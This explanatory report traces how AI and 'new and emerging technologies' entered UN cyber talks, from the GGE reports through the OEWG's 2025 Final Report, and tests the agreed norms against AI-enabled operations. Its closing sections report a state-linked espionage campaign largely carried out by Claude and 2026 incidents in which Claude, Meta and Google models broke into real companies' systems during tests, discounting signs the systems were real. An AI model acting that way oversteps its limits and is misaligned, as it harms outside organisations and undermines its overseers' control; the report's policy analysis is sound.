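# AI and emerging technologies in the UN cyber talks: the GGE, the OEWG and the Global Mechanism

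## The UN cyber talks and what they said about new technology before 2022

The United Nations uses the term "information and communications technologies" (ICTs) for what most people call cyber or digital technology. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, has had the effect of ICTs on international security on its agenda since 1998, when it adopted a first resolution on "developments in the field of information and telecommunications". That agenda item has led to six groups of experts, two working groups open to all states and, since March 2026, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism.

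For most of the period before 2022, Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) conducted the talks. These groups are small, with experts from 15 states for the 2013 report, 20 for the 2015 report, and 25 for each group after that. The experts meet in private and issue findings only if all of them agree. They reached agreement in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, but failed to in 2004 and 2017. An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. The first ran from 2019 to 2021, alongside the last GGE, and the second from 2021 to 2025.

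Both kinds of group work by consensus, meaning that a report is adopted only if no state formally objects. The chair revises a draft over several rounds of comments until nobody objects or time runs out, so any state can hold up a text over a single sentence. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that the second OEWG's agreed reports could not fully reflect all views for this reason. A finished report goes to the General Assembly. In resolution 70/237, member states agreed to be guided by the 2015 report, and the United Nations' *Open-ended working group* lists later decisions and resolutions to the same effect. These endorsements give the reports political weight but do not make them legally binding.

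The reports have much the same sections: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (such as directories of whom to call in a crisis) and capacity-building (help for states with fewer resources). The OEWG reports add a section on how the talks should continue. The threat section describes dangers but creates no duties. The norms are 11 voluntary expectations of state conduct, lettered (a) to (k), which the 2015 GGE set out in paragraph 13 of its report. Three cover things states should not do, and the other eight cover things they should do. None singles out a particular kind of technology. Diplomats call the whole body of agreed material "the framework" and describe it as "cumulative and evolving".

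### From botnets to no names at all: 2013 and 2015

The 2010 GGE was the first to agree on a report, which dealt mainly with who might misuse ICTs and what they might attack. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a chapter of the UNIDIR volume, lists terrorism, armed conflict, intelligence operations, attacks on critical infrastructure and disrupted supply chains among the report's themes.

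The next group, of 15 experts, was more specific about threats, which it covered in paragraphs 5 to 10 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), document A/68/98. The experts first noted that ICTs are "dual-use" and that any device can be the source or the target of misuse. In paragraph 6 they cited "sophisticated malicious tools and techniques, such as bot-nets". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. The experts worried that a government attacked through one might blame the wrong country, and they warned of "mistaken attribution and unintended escalation". In paragraph 9 they turned to technologies that make a society more exposed, including industrial control systems, which are the computers that run plants and pipelines, and "mobile communications devices, web services, social networks and cloud computing services".

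The list does not include AI, and the words "autonomy" and "automation" appear nowhere in the report, although botnets and industrial control systems both do much without human involvement. The experts offered a method for dealing with later technologies rather than a forecast of them. They wrote in paragraph 34 that progress would be "iterative" because technology kept changing, and acknowledged in paragraph 16 that "additional norms could be developed over time".

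The 2015 group dropped the list. In paragraphs 3 to 8 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), document A/70/174, the 20 experts named no technology narrower than ICTs themselves. They wrote about a "dramatic increase in incidents", states building ICT capabilities for military purposes, attacks on critical infrastructure, and terrorists. AI, autonomy and automation are absent here too. In paragraph 7, the experts counted "the speed at which malicious ICT actions can occur" among the things that raise risk, but that sentence is about criminals and terrorists, their motives and the difficulty of tracing them, and nothing in it refers to machines making decisions.

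The threat sections do not always repeat the technologies named in earlier reports. The 2013 report described cloud computing as a security challenge and the 2015 report did not mention it, although nobody had declared it safe in the meantime. In paragraph 6 of their report, the 2021 experts reaffirmed that the serious threats in earlier reports "persist". If a report leaves out a technology, that is therefore weak evidence of what governments thought about it.

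### The group that failed in 2017

Karsten Geier of Germany chaired the fifth GGE, which had 25 members and met four times between August 2016 and June 2017, according to its United Nations report. The talks collapsed on 23 June 2017 because of disagreement over international law.

According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*, the dispute was over three additions to the legal principles that the 2015 group had accepted. The draft would have affirmed the right to take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make a wrongdoer stop), the right of self-defence, and the application of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Cuba rejected the text, and Russia and China reportedly did too.

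In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), Michele Markoff, speaking for the United States, regretted the outcome and argued that a report on peaceful settlement had to include the lawful ways in which a state can respond to an attack. Cuba objected that the same passages put malicious use of ICTs on a par with an armed attack, so that a state calling itself the victim could invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, and respond with force. The 2015 experts had avoided this dispute by leaving out the contested terms. Paragraph 28 of their report refers to an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" without mentioning self-defence, and lists principles such as distinction and proportionality without naming humanitarian law. The 2017 draft failed when some members insisted on naming both.

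Little is publicly known of what this group said about emerging threats. It did not agree on a text, so there is no agreed section on threats and no agreed record of any discussion of AI. The public dispute afterwards was about law. Geier briefed the Assembly's disarmament committee that October, at the session recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017), but a chair's briefing does not have the standing of a text that 25 governments have accepted.

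### What the first OEWG left to its chair

The first OEWG is easier to follow because its chair, the Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, published drafts. The drafts show that delegates raised machine learning and autonomy, but the text that states adopted includes neither subject.

Paragraph 18 of the United Nations' *Second “Pre-draft” of the report of the OEWG* (2020), from May 2020, lists concerns including hidden functions in products, the hoarding of software vulnerabilities and "increasing automation and autonomy in ICT operations". Paragraph 21 lists technological trends that might create new openings for attackers, starting with "progress in machine learning and quantum computing" and continuing with connected household and industrial devices (the "Internet of Things"), distributed ledgers, cloud computing and big data.

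In such drafts, "States" as the subject of a sentence signals broad support, and "some States" signals less. A point attributed to no one may rest on a single delegation. The concern about autonomy "was put forward", with no mention of who raised it. The wording on machine learning signaled slightly more support. By January 2021, Lauber's wording was that "States" recognized the general point that new technology may increase the opportunities for attack, although the list of examples was still not attributed to anyone.

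That January text, the United Nations' *Draft substantive report (zero draft)* (2021), also had a new layout. Lauber divided the threat section into "Discussions", for views delegates had expressed, and "Conclusions", for what they agreed on. He put autonomy (paragraph 16) and machine learning (paragraph 17) under "Discussions". All eight paragraphs under "Conclusions" use the wording that states "agreed", and none mentions either subject.

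On 12 March 2021 the group adopted the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), document A/75/816. Annex I is the consensus report, and its threat section, paragraphs 15 to 23, does not mention AI, machine learning, automation or autonomy. Annex II is the Chair's Summary, which Lauber issued on his own responsibility with a warning that it did not represent the consensus view. Paragraphs 7 and 8 of the summary contain the sentences on autonomy and machine learning, in almost the same words as in January.

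One part of the old passage did get into the consensus text. In paragraph 23, states concluded that "it is the misuse of such technologies, not the technologies themselves", that causes concern. In the drafts, this reassurance was followed by a "nonetheless", or words to that effect, and a list of technologies that might cause trouble. States agreed only to the reassurance, and the warning remained the chair's own.

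The drafts do not show that anyone singled out AI for removal. Machine learning was cut along with cloud computing, which the 2013 experts had named by consensus, so a specific objection to each item on the list is unlikely. The cuts also went beyond technology. Persi Paoli and colleagues find that the final report dropped or toned down several themes that delegates had debated at length, including disinformation, interference in elections and the stockpiling of vulnerabilities. Whole blocks of "Discussions", including the material on AI, moved to the Chair's Summary. The sentence about autonomy had less support from the start, so an objection to it is harder to rule out.

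Lauber also annexed written proposals for norms. One, from Belarus, asked states to renounce the creation of new ICTs "specifically designed to harm" other countries' infrastructure. Such a rule would cover an AI hacking tool built for that purpose without mentioning AI, but it remained a proposal.

States said in paragraph 80 of the consensus report that future UN processes should consider such perspectives further. However, Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that states attached no recommendation to the threat section. The second OEWG therefore inherited machine learning as a topic that states had already raised, but it had no instruction to act on it.

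### "New and emerging technologies": the 2021 expert report

The sixth and last GGE agreed its own report eleven weeks after the OEWG finished. Its 25 experts, chaired by Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, almost certainly knew what delegates had raised in the larger OEWG. All their governments had seats there, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and UNIDIR supported both groups. Singapore's expert, David Koh, had also chaired the OEWG's consultation with companies and civil society.

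The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), document A/76/135, does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "automation" or "autonomy" in any of its 98 paragraphs. The experts instead wrote "new and emerging technologies", a phrase that does not appear in the 2013 or 2015 reports or in the OEWG's consensus text.

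The experts first referred to new and emerging technologies in paragraph 11, in the threat section. They wrote that these technologies are "expanding development opportunities", yet their changing properties "also expand the attack surface, creating new vectors and vulnerabilities". The attack surface is the sum of the points at which an intruder can try to get in, and a vector is a route through one of them. The sentence closely resembles one that the OEWG had just left to its chair, which said that technological advances "may offer development opportunities" but "may also expand attack surfaces". The experts probably had the OEWG's wording in front of them. If so, they made it firmer by removing "may", and they cut machine learning, quantum computing, ledgers, cloud and big data from the examples. Their text names only the Internet of Things and "operational technology", the systems that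 control physical equipment. They wrote that keeping attackers from exploiting these "has become a serious challenge".

Paragraph 11 is about new technology as a target. A hospital that installs networked pumps or an AI system gives an intruder more to attack. The paragraph does not cover attackers who use new technology as a tool, as in an AI-enabled cyber operation, where an AI system writes the malware or carries out part of the intrusion. The experts came closest to this in paragraph 9, which refers to states and others using "more complex and sophisticated ICT capabilities". That phrase would cover AI, but it would also cover any sophisticated malware.

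The phrase appears again in paragraph 40, in the guidance on norm (e), which concerns human rights. The experts wrote that new and emerging technologies may have "important human rights and ICT security implications". To address these, states "may consider" investing in technical and legal measures to make ICTs more inclusive and prevent harm to "members of individual communities or groups". Someone worried about a biased algorithm could cite this paragraph, but it would be hard to hold a government to it, because "may consider" is about the weakest wording used in UN texts.

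The remaining reference is in paragraph 57(a), under norm (i), which covers the supply chain for ICT products. The experts suggested national frameworks for managing supply-chain risk, which may include risk assessments that weigh, among other factors, "the benefits and risks of new technologies". This is the most practical of the three paragraphs, since a ministry could set up a check on a new kind of product before the state depends on it. It is also the narrowest, because it concerns what a state buys and not what an adversary may do with the same technology.

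### Why the experts did not name AI

One explanation is that the general wording was deliberate. A rule about conduct does not become outdated when a particular tool does. Paragraph 8 of the Chair's Summary records that delegates to the OEWG had emphasized that measures to promote responsible behaviour should "remain technology-neutral", and the 2015 experts had written a complete threat section without naming a single technology. General wording is also easier to negotiate, and after the collapse of 2017 the experts had good reason to avoid words that might start a new argument.

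But the neutrality principle applied to measures, and it did not prevent anyone from naming threats. The 2013 experts named botnets. The Chair's Summary mentions machine learning and quantum computing right after its call for neutrality, in the same paragraph. The 2021 experts named the Internet of Things in the paragraph where AI would have belonged, so a policy of naming no technologies cannot explain why AI is absent from it.

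The other explanation, that AI did not yet seem urgent, fits the record better. In 2013 and again in 2021, the experts named technologies that were already giving governments trouble. Botnets were a present nuisance and insecure devices had "become" a serious challenge, whereas the OEWG's drafts mentioned only "progress in" machine learning, a trend to watch. The timing of the change also supports this explanation. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, states talked mostly about critical infrastructure and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until someone pays) in the first year or so of the second OEWG. Their first progress report, in 2022, still referred only to "new and emerging technologies". Interventions on AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although no principle of UN drafting had changed in the meantime.

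This remains an inference. GGEs do not publish their drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether an expert proposed a line on AI in the spring of 2021 and was talked out of it by a colleague. The two explanations can also both be true, since everyone can easily accept a general phrase on a topic that nobody is pressing. The OEWG drafts do show that governments were aware of the subject. They had machine learning and autonomy before them in writing from May 2020 at the latest, and for two years they did not think either one worth a sentence in an agreed text.

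## How AI entered the OEWG's reports, 2022 to 2025

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the second OEWG. States adopted a progress report each July from 2022 to 2024 and a Final Report on 11 July 2025. All four reports use the phrase "new and emerging technologies", which the group took from the 2021 GGE report, but AI appears by name only in those from 2024 and 2025.

The 2022 report is document A/77/275. The 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, are documents A/78/265 and A/79/214, respectively. The last, *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), is document A/80/257.

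| Report | Paragraphs | Wording that covers AI | Effects listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | "New and emerging technologies" | A larger attack surface |
| 2023 | 17 | "New and emerging technologies" | A larger attack surface; more need for data security |
| 2024 | 22–24 | AI, machine learning | Faster, better-targeted, more numerous and more damaging attacks; cascading harm; stronger defences |
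| 2025 | 26–27 | AI, large language models, generative models | Lower barriers to entry for attackers; AI-generated malware; deep fakes; both vulnerabilities and security solutions |

The 2023 paragraph repeats the 2021 experts' warnings about the attack surface, operational technology and the Internet of Things almost word for word, and cites their report in a footnote. States added a sentence on data security, which the group's mandate mentions. The record of what delegates said in the meetings is very different from the agreed texts, which on their own would suggest that governments had learned nothing new about technology in two years.

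### Why the 2023 report left AI out

The group's first formal session after the release of ChatGPT opened on 6 March 2023. Persi Paoli and colleagues list El Salvador, Germany, Kenya, Mauritius and Singapore among the delegations that discussed AI that week. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. El Salvador and France worried that such models would make ordinary cybercrime worse. Bangladesh and Mauritius spoke about misinformation, and Germany and Australia about bias in training data. At least five delegations, including Japan and Czechia, raised the prospect of machines making decisions on their own.

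China objected at the same session and again in July, when Russia also objected, as did Nicaragua on behalf of a group of like-minded states. They were concerned that discussing AI would take the OEWG beyond its mandate and into the work of other UN processes. They spoke in the first two meetings of the session at which states had to agree on the 2023 report. Any one of them could have held up a paragraph on AI, and the text adopted on 28 July does not contain one. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not say that the objections caused the omission, but this is the most likely cause, because they describe concern about AI as widespread by then.

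The objection had some force against part of what delegates had raised in March, but it was a weak reason for leaving out AI altogether. In resolution 75/240 the General Assembly had told the group to study "existing and potential threats in the sphere of information security, inter alia, data security". The resolution mentions neither AI nor ransomware, yet states put ransomware in the 2023 report without difficulty. An AI system that writes malware is plainly a threat to information security. Biased training data and misinformation in general are much harder to fit under that heading.

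Governments on every side argued that certain subjects fell outside the OEWG's mandate. In the first year of the talks, the European Union and the United Kingdom were among the critics of a Chinese initiative on data security, and part of the dispute was over whether the mandate covered the subject. In July 2024 Russia, North Korea and Nicaragua's group complained that wording on cryptocurrency stretched the OEWG's scope, but the wording went into the report anyway.

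### The terms on which AI got in

On 12 July 2024, states agreed for the first time to mention AI in an OEWG report, sixteen months after delegates had raised ChatGPT. Persi Paoli and colleagues give examples of states objecting that AI was outside the group's mandate, all from the two sessions of 2023. Their list is not complete, but the opposition seems to have eased after that.

In paragraph 23 of the OEWG's 2024 report, states expressed "particular concern" about the safety and security of AI systems and of training data, "as used in the context of ICT security". They also called for a better understanding of the risks of AI "in terms of how they related to ICT security". These qualifications add no technical information, but they keep the paragraph within the OEWG's mandate, which probably made it acceptable to governments that had objected a year earlier.

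States also softened the general warning. In 2023 they wrote that the changing properties of new technologies "expand the attack surface". In 2024 they wrote that these properties "could potentially have implications" for international security, and they began the sentence that names AI by saying that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". They then cited resilience, stronger networks and quicker responses to incidents as benefits of AI for defenders.

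In the warnings that remained, states wrote that new technologies "could also increase the speed and enhance the targeting potential" of malicious activity, and that AI "is likely to increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. They added that such attacks might set off cascading effects, in which one system's failure brings down others, and so cause unintended harm to individuals and critical infrastructure.

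The threat sections of the 2024 and 2025 reports do not mention two of the concerns from March 2023, autonomous decision-making and biased training data. Autonomy had already appeared in the first OEWG's drafts in 2020, so this was at least the second time that delegates raised it and states left it out of an agreed text.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also tried to measure how much attention AI received compared with other threats. They divided the talks into four cycles, each ending with a negotiated report, and counted AI separately from other emerging technologies. Within each cycle, they ranked nine themes by how often states' interventions matched a list of keywords for each theme. This measures attention rather than opinion, so a speech arguing that AI was outside the group's remit would raise AI's score just as much as a warning about AI-written malware. The ranking can show when AI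 became a common topic, but not why states accepted or rejected a particular clause.

### From 2024 to 2025, clause by clause

The passage on AI and quantum computing shrank from about 270 words in 2024 to about 160 in the Final Report. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the Final Report's threat section as considerably more detailed than the earlier ones. That is fair for the section as a whole, which has new material on data centres, virtual private networks and the market for hacking tools, but less fair for AI. In a footnote, they compare the 2025 paragraph on AI with the 2023 text, which did not mention AI at all and so is an easier comparison than the longer 2024 passage.

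In 2025, states added one long sentence about AI to the agreed text. They wrote, in part, that AI models such as LLMs and generative models "have also reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, "including through AI-generated malware and deep fakes". (A deep fake is a synthetic image, recording or video of a real person.) Lower barriers let people without much skill do what used to require an expert. Delegates had made these points 28 months earlier, in March 2023. Malaysia had mentioned lower barriers to entry, Japan and El Salvador had warned that AI would increase the scale and speed of attacks, for instance by generating malware, and Bangladesh had raised deception by means such as deep fakes.

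The other addition is about quantum computers, which may one day break much of the encryption now in use. In the paragraph's most practical advice, States highlighted the need to develop and deploy post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand such machines, and to prepare for the move to it.

The deletions were more extensive. States removed the sentence on speed and targeting, the sentence on the volume and impact of attacks, and the warning about cascading harm from AI-assisted operations, although paragraph 17 still refers to cascading effects from attacks on critical infrastructure in general. They also removed the call for security throughout the life cycle of new technologies, including AI. That deletion matters less than it seems, because in paragraph 23 they asked for "security-by-design throughout the lifecycle of ICT products and services", which would normally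 cover AI systems sold as software.

States also shortened the list of benefits, replacing the examples of what AI can do for defenders with a general remark that new technologies create "both vulnerabilities as well as security solutions" and a mention of "exponential opportunities". They dropped their statement that promoting peaceful uses of new technologies is in everyone's interest, although paragraph 15 has a similar line about ICTs.

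Two smaller changes make the text broader. States dropped the qualification "as used in the context of ICT security" when describing the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and training data. Paragraph 27, on data protection, now names AI among the technologies concerned, while the corresponding 2024 paragraph used only a general phrase.

### The last drafts

According to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*, Gafoor released a "Zero Draft" and then a revised version, Rev.1, as the basis for the final session in July. Another draft followed on 9 July, midway through that session. Gafoor sent out the last version with a letter, circulated by the United Nations (2025) on 10 July, in which he described his changes as adjustments to "fine-tune the overall balance". In the United Nations (2025) transcript of the next meeting, he begins by apologising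 that this text had come out much later than he had anticipated. States adopted it on 11 July, so delegations had very little time to argue over individual clauses.

El Salvador described in detail what had been cut from the threat section. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), which collects the reservations and comments that governments submitted after the adoption. El Salvador regretted the loss of passages from the Zero Draft on the combined use of ICTs and conventional weapons, and on crime as a threat to international security. It also regretted the loss of the list of critical sectors, such as health and energy, and of a reference to the people affected by ransomware. It had only praise for paragraph 26, which covers AI, because it had proposed the wording on post-quantum cryptography. El Salvador had been one of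 the first to raise AI in 2023, so its lack of objection suggests that the shorter passage was acceptable even to a government that had wanted AI in the reports.

### What governments wanted from the text

Nigeria, speaking for the African Group at the start of the July session, was among the delegations that described emerging technologies as a "threat multiplier". According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the group argued more broadly that malicious activity endangers African states' efforts to digitalize, protect public institutions and keep the public's trust. A tool that turns more people into capable attackers is a serious problem for a government moving its services online with few trained staff, so such a government has good reason to want the risk spelled out.

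The United States and Israel had stressed that AI can help defenders, especially in detecting and responding to attacks. Malaysia and South Africa made similar points. The argument for this emphasis is that defenders need AI as much as attackers do, and that a text listing only dangers could be used to justify restricting the tools that protect people.

Most of these governments held both views and disagreed about how much weight to give each. According to UNIDIR's notes, South Korea and Pakistan each described AI and quantum computing as both a threat multiplier and neutral within a single meeting. Malaysia raised both the lower barriers for attackers and the benefits for defenders in one session.

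Russia objected for a different reason. Its statement after the adoption opposed "splitting" the agenda into "supposedly independent topics", including AI, quantum computing, ransomware and undersea cables. Russia said this would widen the technological gap between states at the expense of those that need assistance. Unlike in 2023, Russia was opposing separate treatment for each subject. It no longer claimed that everything on its list was outside the mandate, since nobody by then disputed that ransomware belonged in these talks. Russia did not explain how discussing AI separately would widen the gap, and the African Group's position is evidence against the claim, since those states had asked for more attention to the threats they faced.

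Iran thought the threat section left out too much, particularly on the responsibilities of private companies and of online platforms with influence across borders. It proposed listing every threat that states had raised over the five years, for later use. The list would have preserved the points about autonomy and biased data that no agreed report included, but states did not take up the idea.

### Whether technology is neutral

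In 2024, states added a statement that technologies are neutral to the OEWG's report, in the same sentence as AI, and they repeated it in 2025. States had already agreed to much the same statement in the first OEWG's report. It means that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, which differs from a technology-neutral rule, one that applies to conduct whatever tool is used.

Persi Paoli and colleagues place the shift from "threat multipliers" to "neutral technologies" in the last year of the talks. The agreed wording is a year older, so only the way delegates talked can have changed in that last year. The researchers add that the idea was useful because it let delegations acknowledge risks and benefits together without sounding alarmist.

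Cuba disagreed. In its statement after the adoption, it asked for a record that "there is no common understanding on the supposed neutrality of ICTs". Cuba did not fully explain its reasons, but the rest of the statement gives a good idea of them. It wants ICTs used exclusively for peaceful purposes and is worried that some states are developing offensive capabilities. If a tool is neutral, a government can defend building it for military use by promising to use it lawfully. A government that wants to keep the whole field free of weapons therefore has reason to resist the idea that ICTs are neutral. The joint statement that Nicaragua delivered for eleven states, including Cuba, does not address the issue.

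The neutrality claim also has a problem that Cuba did not mention. "Neutral" describes AI in general well enough, but it is misleading about particular systems. In paragraph 23 of the Final Report, states expressed concern about "harmful hidden functions" in products and asked for security by design. Both imply that a product can be dangerous because of how it was built, before anyone misuses it. The same is true of an AI model trained on data that an attacker has tampered with.

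Cuba's statement had little practical effect, because a statement of position does not amend a consensus text. Cuba had also let the same words pass in 2024, and they are the only words in paragraph 26 of the Final Report with a footnote to an earlier agreement. But the statement gives notice that Cuba will contest the phrase if anyone relies on it in the Global Mechanism.

### Weaker or more precise?

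The 2025 text is more precise about the means of attack. The phrase "AI-generated malware" helps a ministry more in deciding what to prepare for than the 2024 wording, "evolution and enhancement of existing tactics, techniques and procedures". The 2025 text is also more definite, stating that AI models "have" lowered the barriers, while the 2024 text described AI as "likely" to make attacks worse.

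But the new sentence, the most specific statement on AI that the OEWG ever agreed, has weaker backing than the 2024 warning about volume and impact. It begins "It was also noted that", with no mention of who noted it, while the 2024 warning began "States also highlighted", which signals broader support.

The warning also shifted towards new attackers. The earlier concerns about speed, targeting and volume apply to any attacker, and matter a great deal when the attacker is a well-equipped state. In 2025 states warned that AI lowers barriers to entry, which is mainly a concern about newcomers, and left out how it makes existing attackers more capable. The Final Report is clearly the weaker text on the consequences of AI-enabled cyber operations.

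The 2024 warnings still stand, however. In the Final Report, states reaffirmed all three progress reports (paragraph 5) and recalled the threats identified in them (paragraph 14). Paragraph 3 describes the four reports together as the foundation for the permanent forum. A diplomat who wants to bring up the speed of AI-enabled attacks can still quote paragraph 22 of the 2024 report as agreed language. Another could object that states did not repeat those words in 2025, but this argument is weaker because states reaffirmed the earlier reports without exception. The two reports are best read together, since the 2024 report covers the effects and the 2025 report covers the means.

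Both still describe dangers, and AI does not appear in the parts of the reports on what states should do about them. In the 2024 report, AI is absent from the sections on norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building, and from all three annexes. The closest passages are in Annex A, a voluntary checklist for putting the 11 norms into practice, where the entries for norms (e) and (i) repeat the 2021 experts' general references to new technologies. The corresponding sections of the Final Report do not name AI either, nor do the provisions in its Annex I that set up the Global Mechanism's thematic groups. The only recommendation attached to the threat section in 2025 is that states should continue to discuss threats and possible cooperative measures, whereas the equivalent recommendation in 2024 included taking the paragraphs on AI into account.

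## Whether the agreed norms and law reach AI-enabled cyber operations

The 2024 and 2025 reports warn about AI but set no rules for it, and the rules that states have agreed on do not mention it. This may not matter much, since a rule against wrecking another country's power grid applies whether a government uses an AI system or human hackers. It is harder to say whether the rule's other conditions, such as intent or knowledge, still fit when software carries out most of the operation or a private company is in charge of it.

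International law binds states, while the 11 norms are voluntary. The United Nations experts wrote in paragraph 15 of their 2021 report that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" anything that international law allows, and states repeated this in 2025. Some of the norms also depend on the legal term "internationally wrongful act", which means conduct that breaches a state's international obligations and is attributable to that state. Governments that disagree about the law will therefore disagree about the norms.

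These five norms matter most for AI:

| Norm | What states should do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Weigh all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution | It guides the state judging the incident, not the attacker |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts | The state must know, and the act must be wrongful |
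| (f) | Not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its services to the public | The activity must also breach international law |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to protect supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Each state decides what is reasonable |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and share information on remedies | It does not settle whom to tell first, or when |

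### What the rules require

The experts explained norm (c) in paragraphs 29 and 30. If a state learns, or is told in good faith, that a wrongful act is coming from or passing through its territory, it should take the steps reasonably available to it to detect, investigate and address the problem. It need not monitor everything on its networks, and if it lacks the means to respond, it may ask other states or companies for help. An affected state should notify the state where the activity originates. That state should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean it accepts the notice as accurate. The experts set no deadline for these steps. They wrote about ending "ongoing activity", but a fast AI system may have finished before the notice arrives.

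Norm (f) does not clearly cover accidental harm. The word "intentionally" applies to damaging critical infrastructure, but the grammar leaves open whether it also applies to impairing services. In 2024 states warned that AI-assisted attacks might spread and cause unintended harm. A government whose AI tool unintentionally shut down a hospital could argue that the norm does not apply. The experts' guidance is more useful here than the norm. In paragraph 46 they encouraged states to subject their own operations to "comprehensive review and oversight" if these might affect another country's critical infrastructure. An intelligence agency could apply that advice to an AI system before deploying it.

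In paragraph 71, which covers the law, the experts affirmed that sovereignty applies to states' use of ICTs, and that states must not intervene in each other's internal affairs, use force against each other, or use proxies to commit wrongful acts. An AI system is not a proxy in the ordinary sense, because it is not a person or group that a government can blame. A government that uses one is responsible for the result much as it would be with any other software.

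The law is least settled for operations that might amount to a use of force. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a sentence in the 2025 Zero Draft under which an ICT operation might count as a use of force if its "scale and effects" matched those of a conventional one. That test would have suited AI-enabled operations well because it depends on the harm done, whatever tool is used. The European Union, South Korea, Australia and others supported the sentence, but Russia, Cuba, Iran and others wanted it removed, and it is not in the Final Report.

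States also made little progress on humanitarian law. In paragraph 40 of the United Nations Final Report, they quoted the 2021 experts, who had written that this law applies only in armed conflict and that "how and when" its principles apply to ICTs needs further study. Four years later, states had agreed on nothing more specific, although Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Senegal and others had asked for more detail. Digital Watch slightly overstates the case when it describes humanitarian law as omitted from the report.

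### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at a few decision points.

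The main legal difficulty is that this was spying, not that it used AI. People chose the targets, and if they worked for a state, that state is responsible for what they did with the model. But international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and lawyers usually take unlawful intervention to involve coercion, which copying files does not. The argument that the operation violated sovereignty is more promising. In paragraph 41(e) of the Final Report, states agreed that conduct short of force may breach sovereignty, "depending on the circumstances", but they did not say which circumstances.

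Norm (f) does little to address data theft, because stealing data neither damages infrastructure nor interrupts a service. In July 2025, the United States raised a related problem, the planting of malware in critical infrastructure ahead of a possible attack. Digital Watch reports that states did not reach consensus on this, so the Final Report does not cover it.

If the intrusions were wrongful, norm (c) would apply to China to the extent that the group worked from Chinese territory and the government knew. It might also apply to the United States, because the experts included acts "transiting through" a country and the group used an American company's service, which may have run on servers there. But the American government had no duty to watch every user of Claude, and it was Anthropic that noticed the activity. The company said it had closed the accounts, warned the affected organizations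 and worked with the authorities. The norms did not require it to do this, since they are addressed to states.

Under norm (b), any government that wants to act on Anthropic's accusation should look at the technical evidence, the scale of the campaign and the wider context, and is encouraged to consult the accused government. In paragraph 71(g) the experts wrote that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and that an operation's origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government. One way AI makes this harder is that much of the best evidence is in the developer's records of what users asked the model to do, and other governments can see only what the developer chooses to share.

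States had already been arguing for years about proof of attribution. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) lists China, Cuba and Pakistan as supporters of an impartial international body for attribution. Russia insisted that accusers "must" prove their claims with indisputable technical facts, a stricter standard than the one in the 2021 report. The Final Report does not record this debate.

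### Models that escaped their tests

The incidents of 2026 are harder to fit under the rules because no government planned or wanted them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

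Norm (f) does not apply, since no state conducted these intrusions or knowingly supported them. Norm (c) probably does not apply either. Strictly speaking, only states commit internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's failed test is not an act of the state. The experts used the term more loosely in paragraph 71(g), which says that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory "to commit such acts". Even on that reading, the host government has to know about the activity. After the first disclosures, governments knew that such tests could go wrong, but norm (c) concerns awareness of an act rather than of a risk.

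Norm (b) is the most useful rule here. A government that detects a skilled intrusion from American territory could easily suspect an American agency. If it follows the norm, it will consider other explanations and talk to the US government before it responds. That works only if someone in the US government knows about the test. States launched a global directory of official contacts in May 2024, and several, including Kazakhstan, Portugal and Australia, saw it as a way to put norm (c) into practice. A host government could use the directory to explain an accident, but only after the company had told it what happened, and none of these norms requires the company to do so.

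Norm (i) comes closest to addressing the cause. In paragraph 58(a) the experts suggested that states require suppliers to build safety and security into their products during design, development and the rest of the lifecycle, and that states consider independent certification. In 2024 and 2025 states added that they should encourage putting product security ahead of speed to market. A government could cite these passages when it requires AI companies to isolate their tests properly. However, a general-purpose model that breaks into a system by mistake falls outside the experts' main concerns, which were products that someone had tampered with, products with hidden functions, and tools made for attack.

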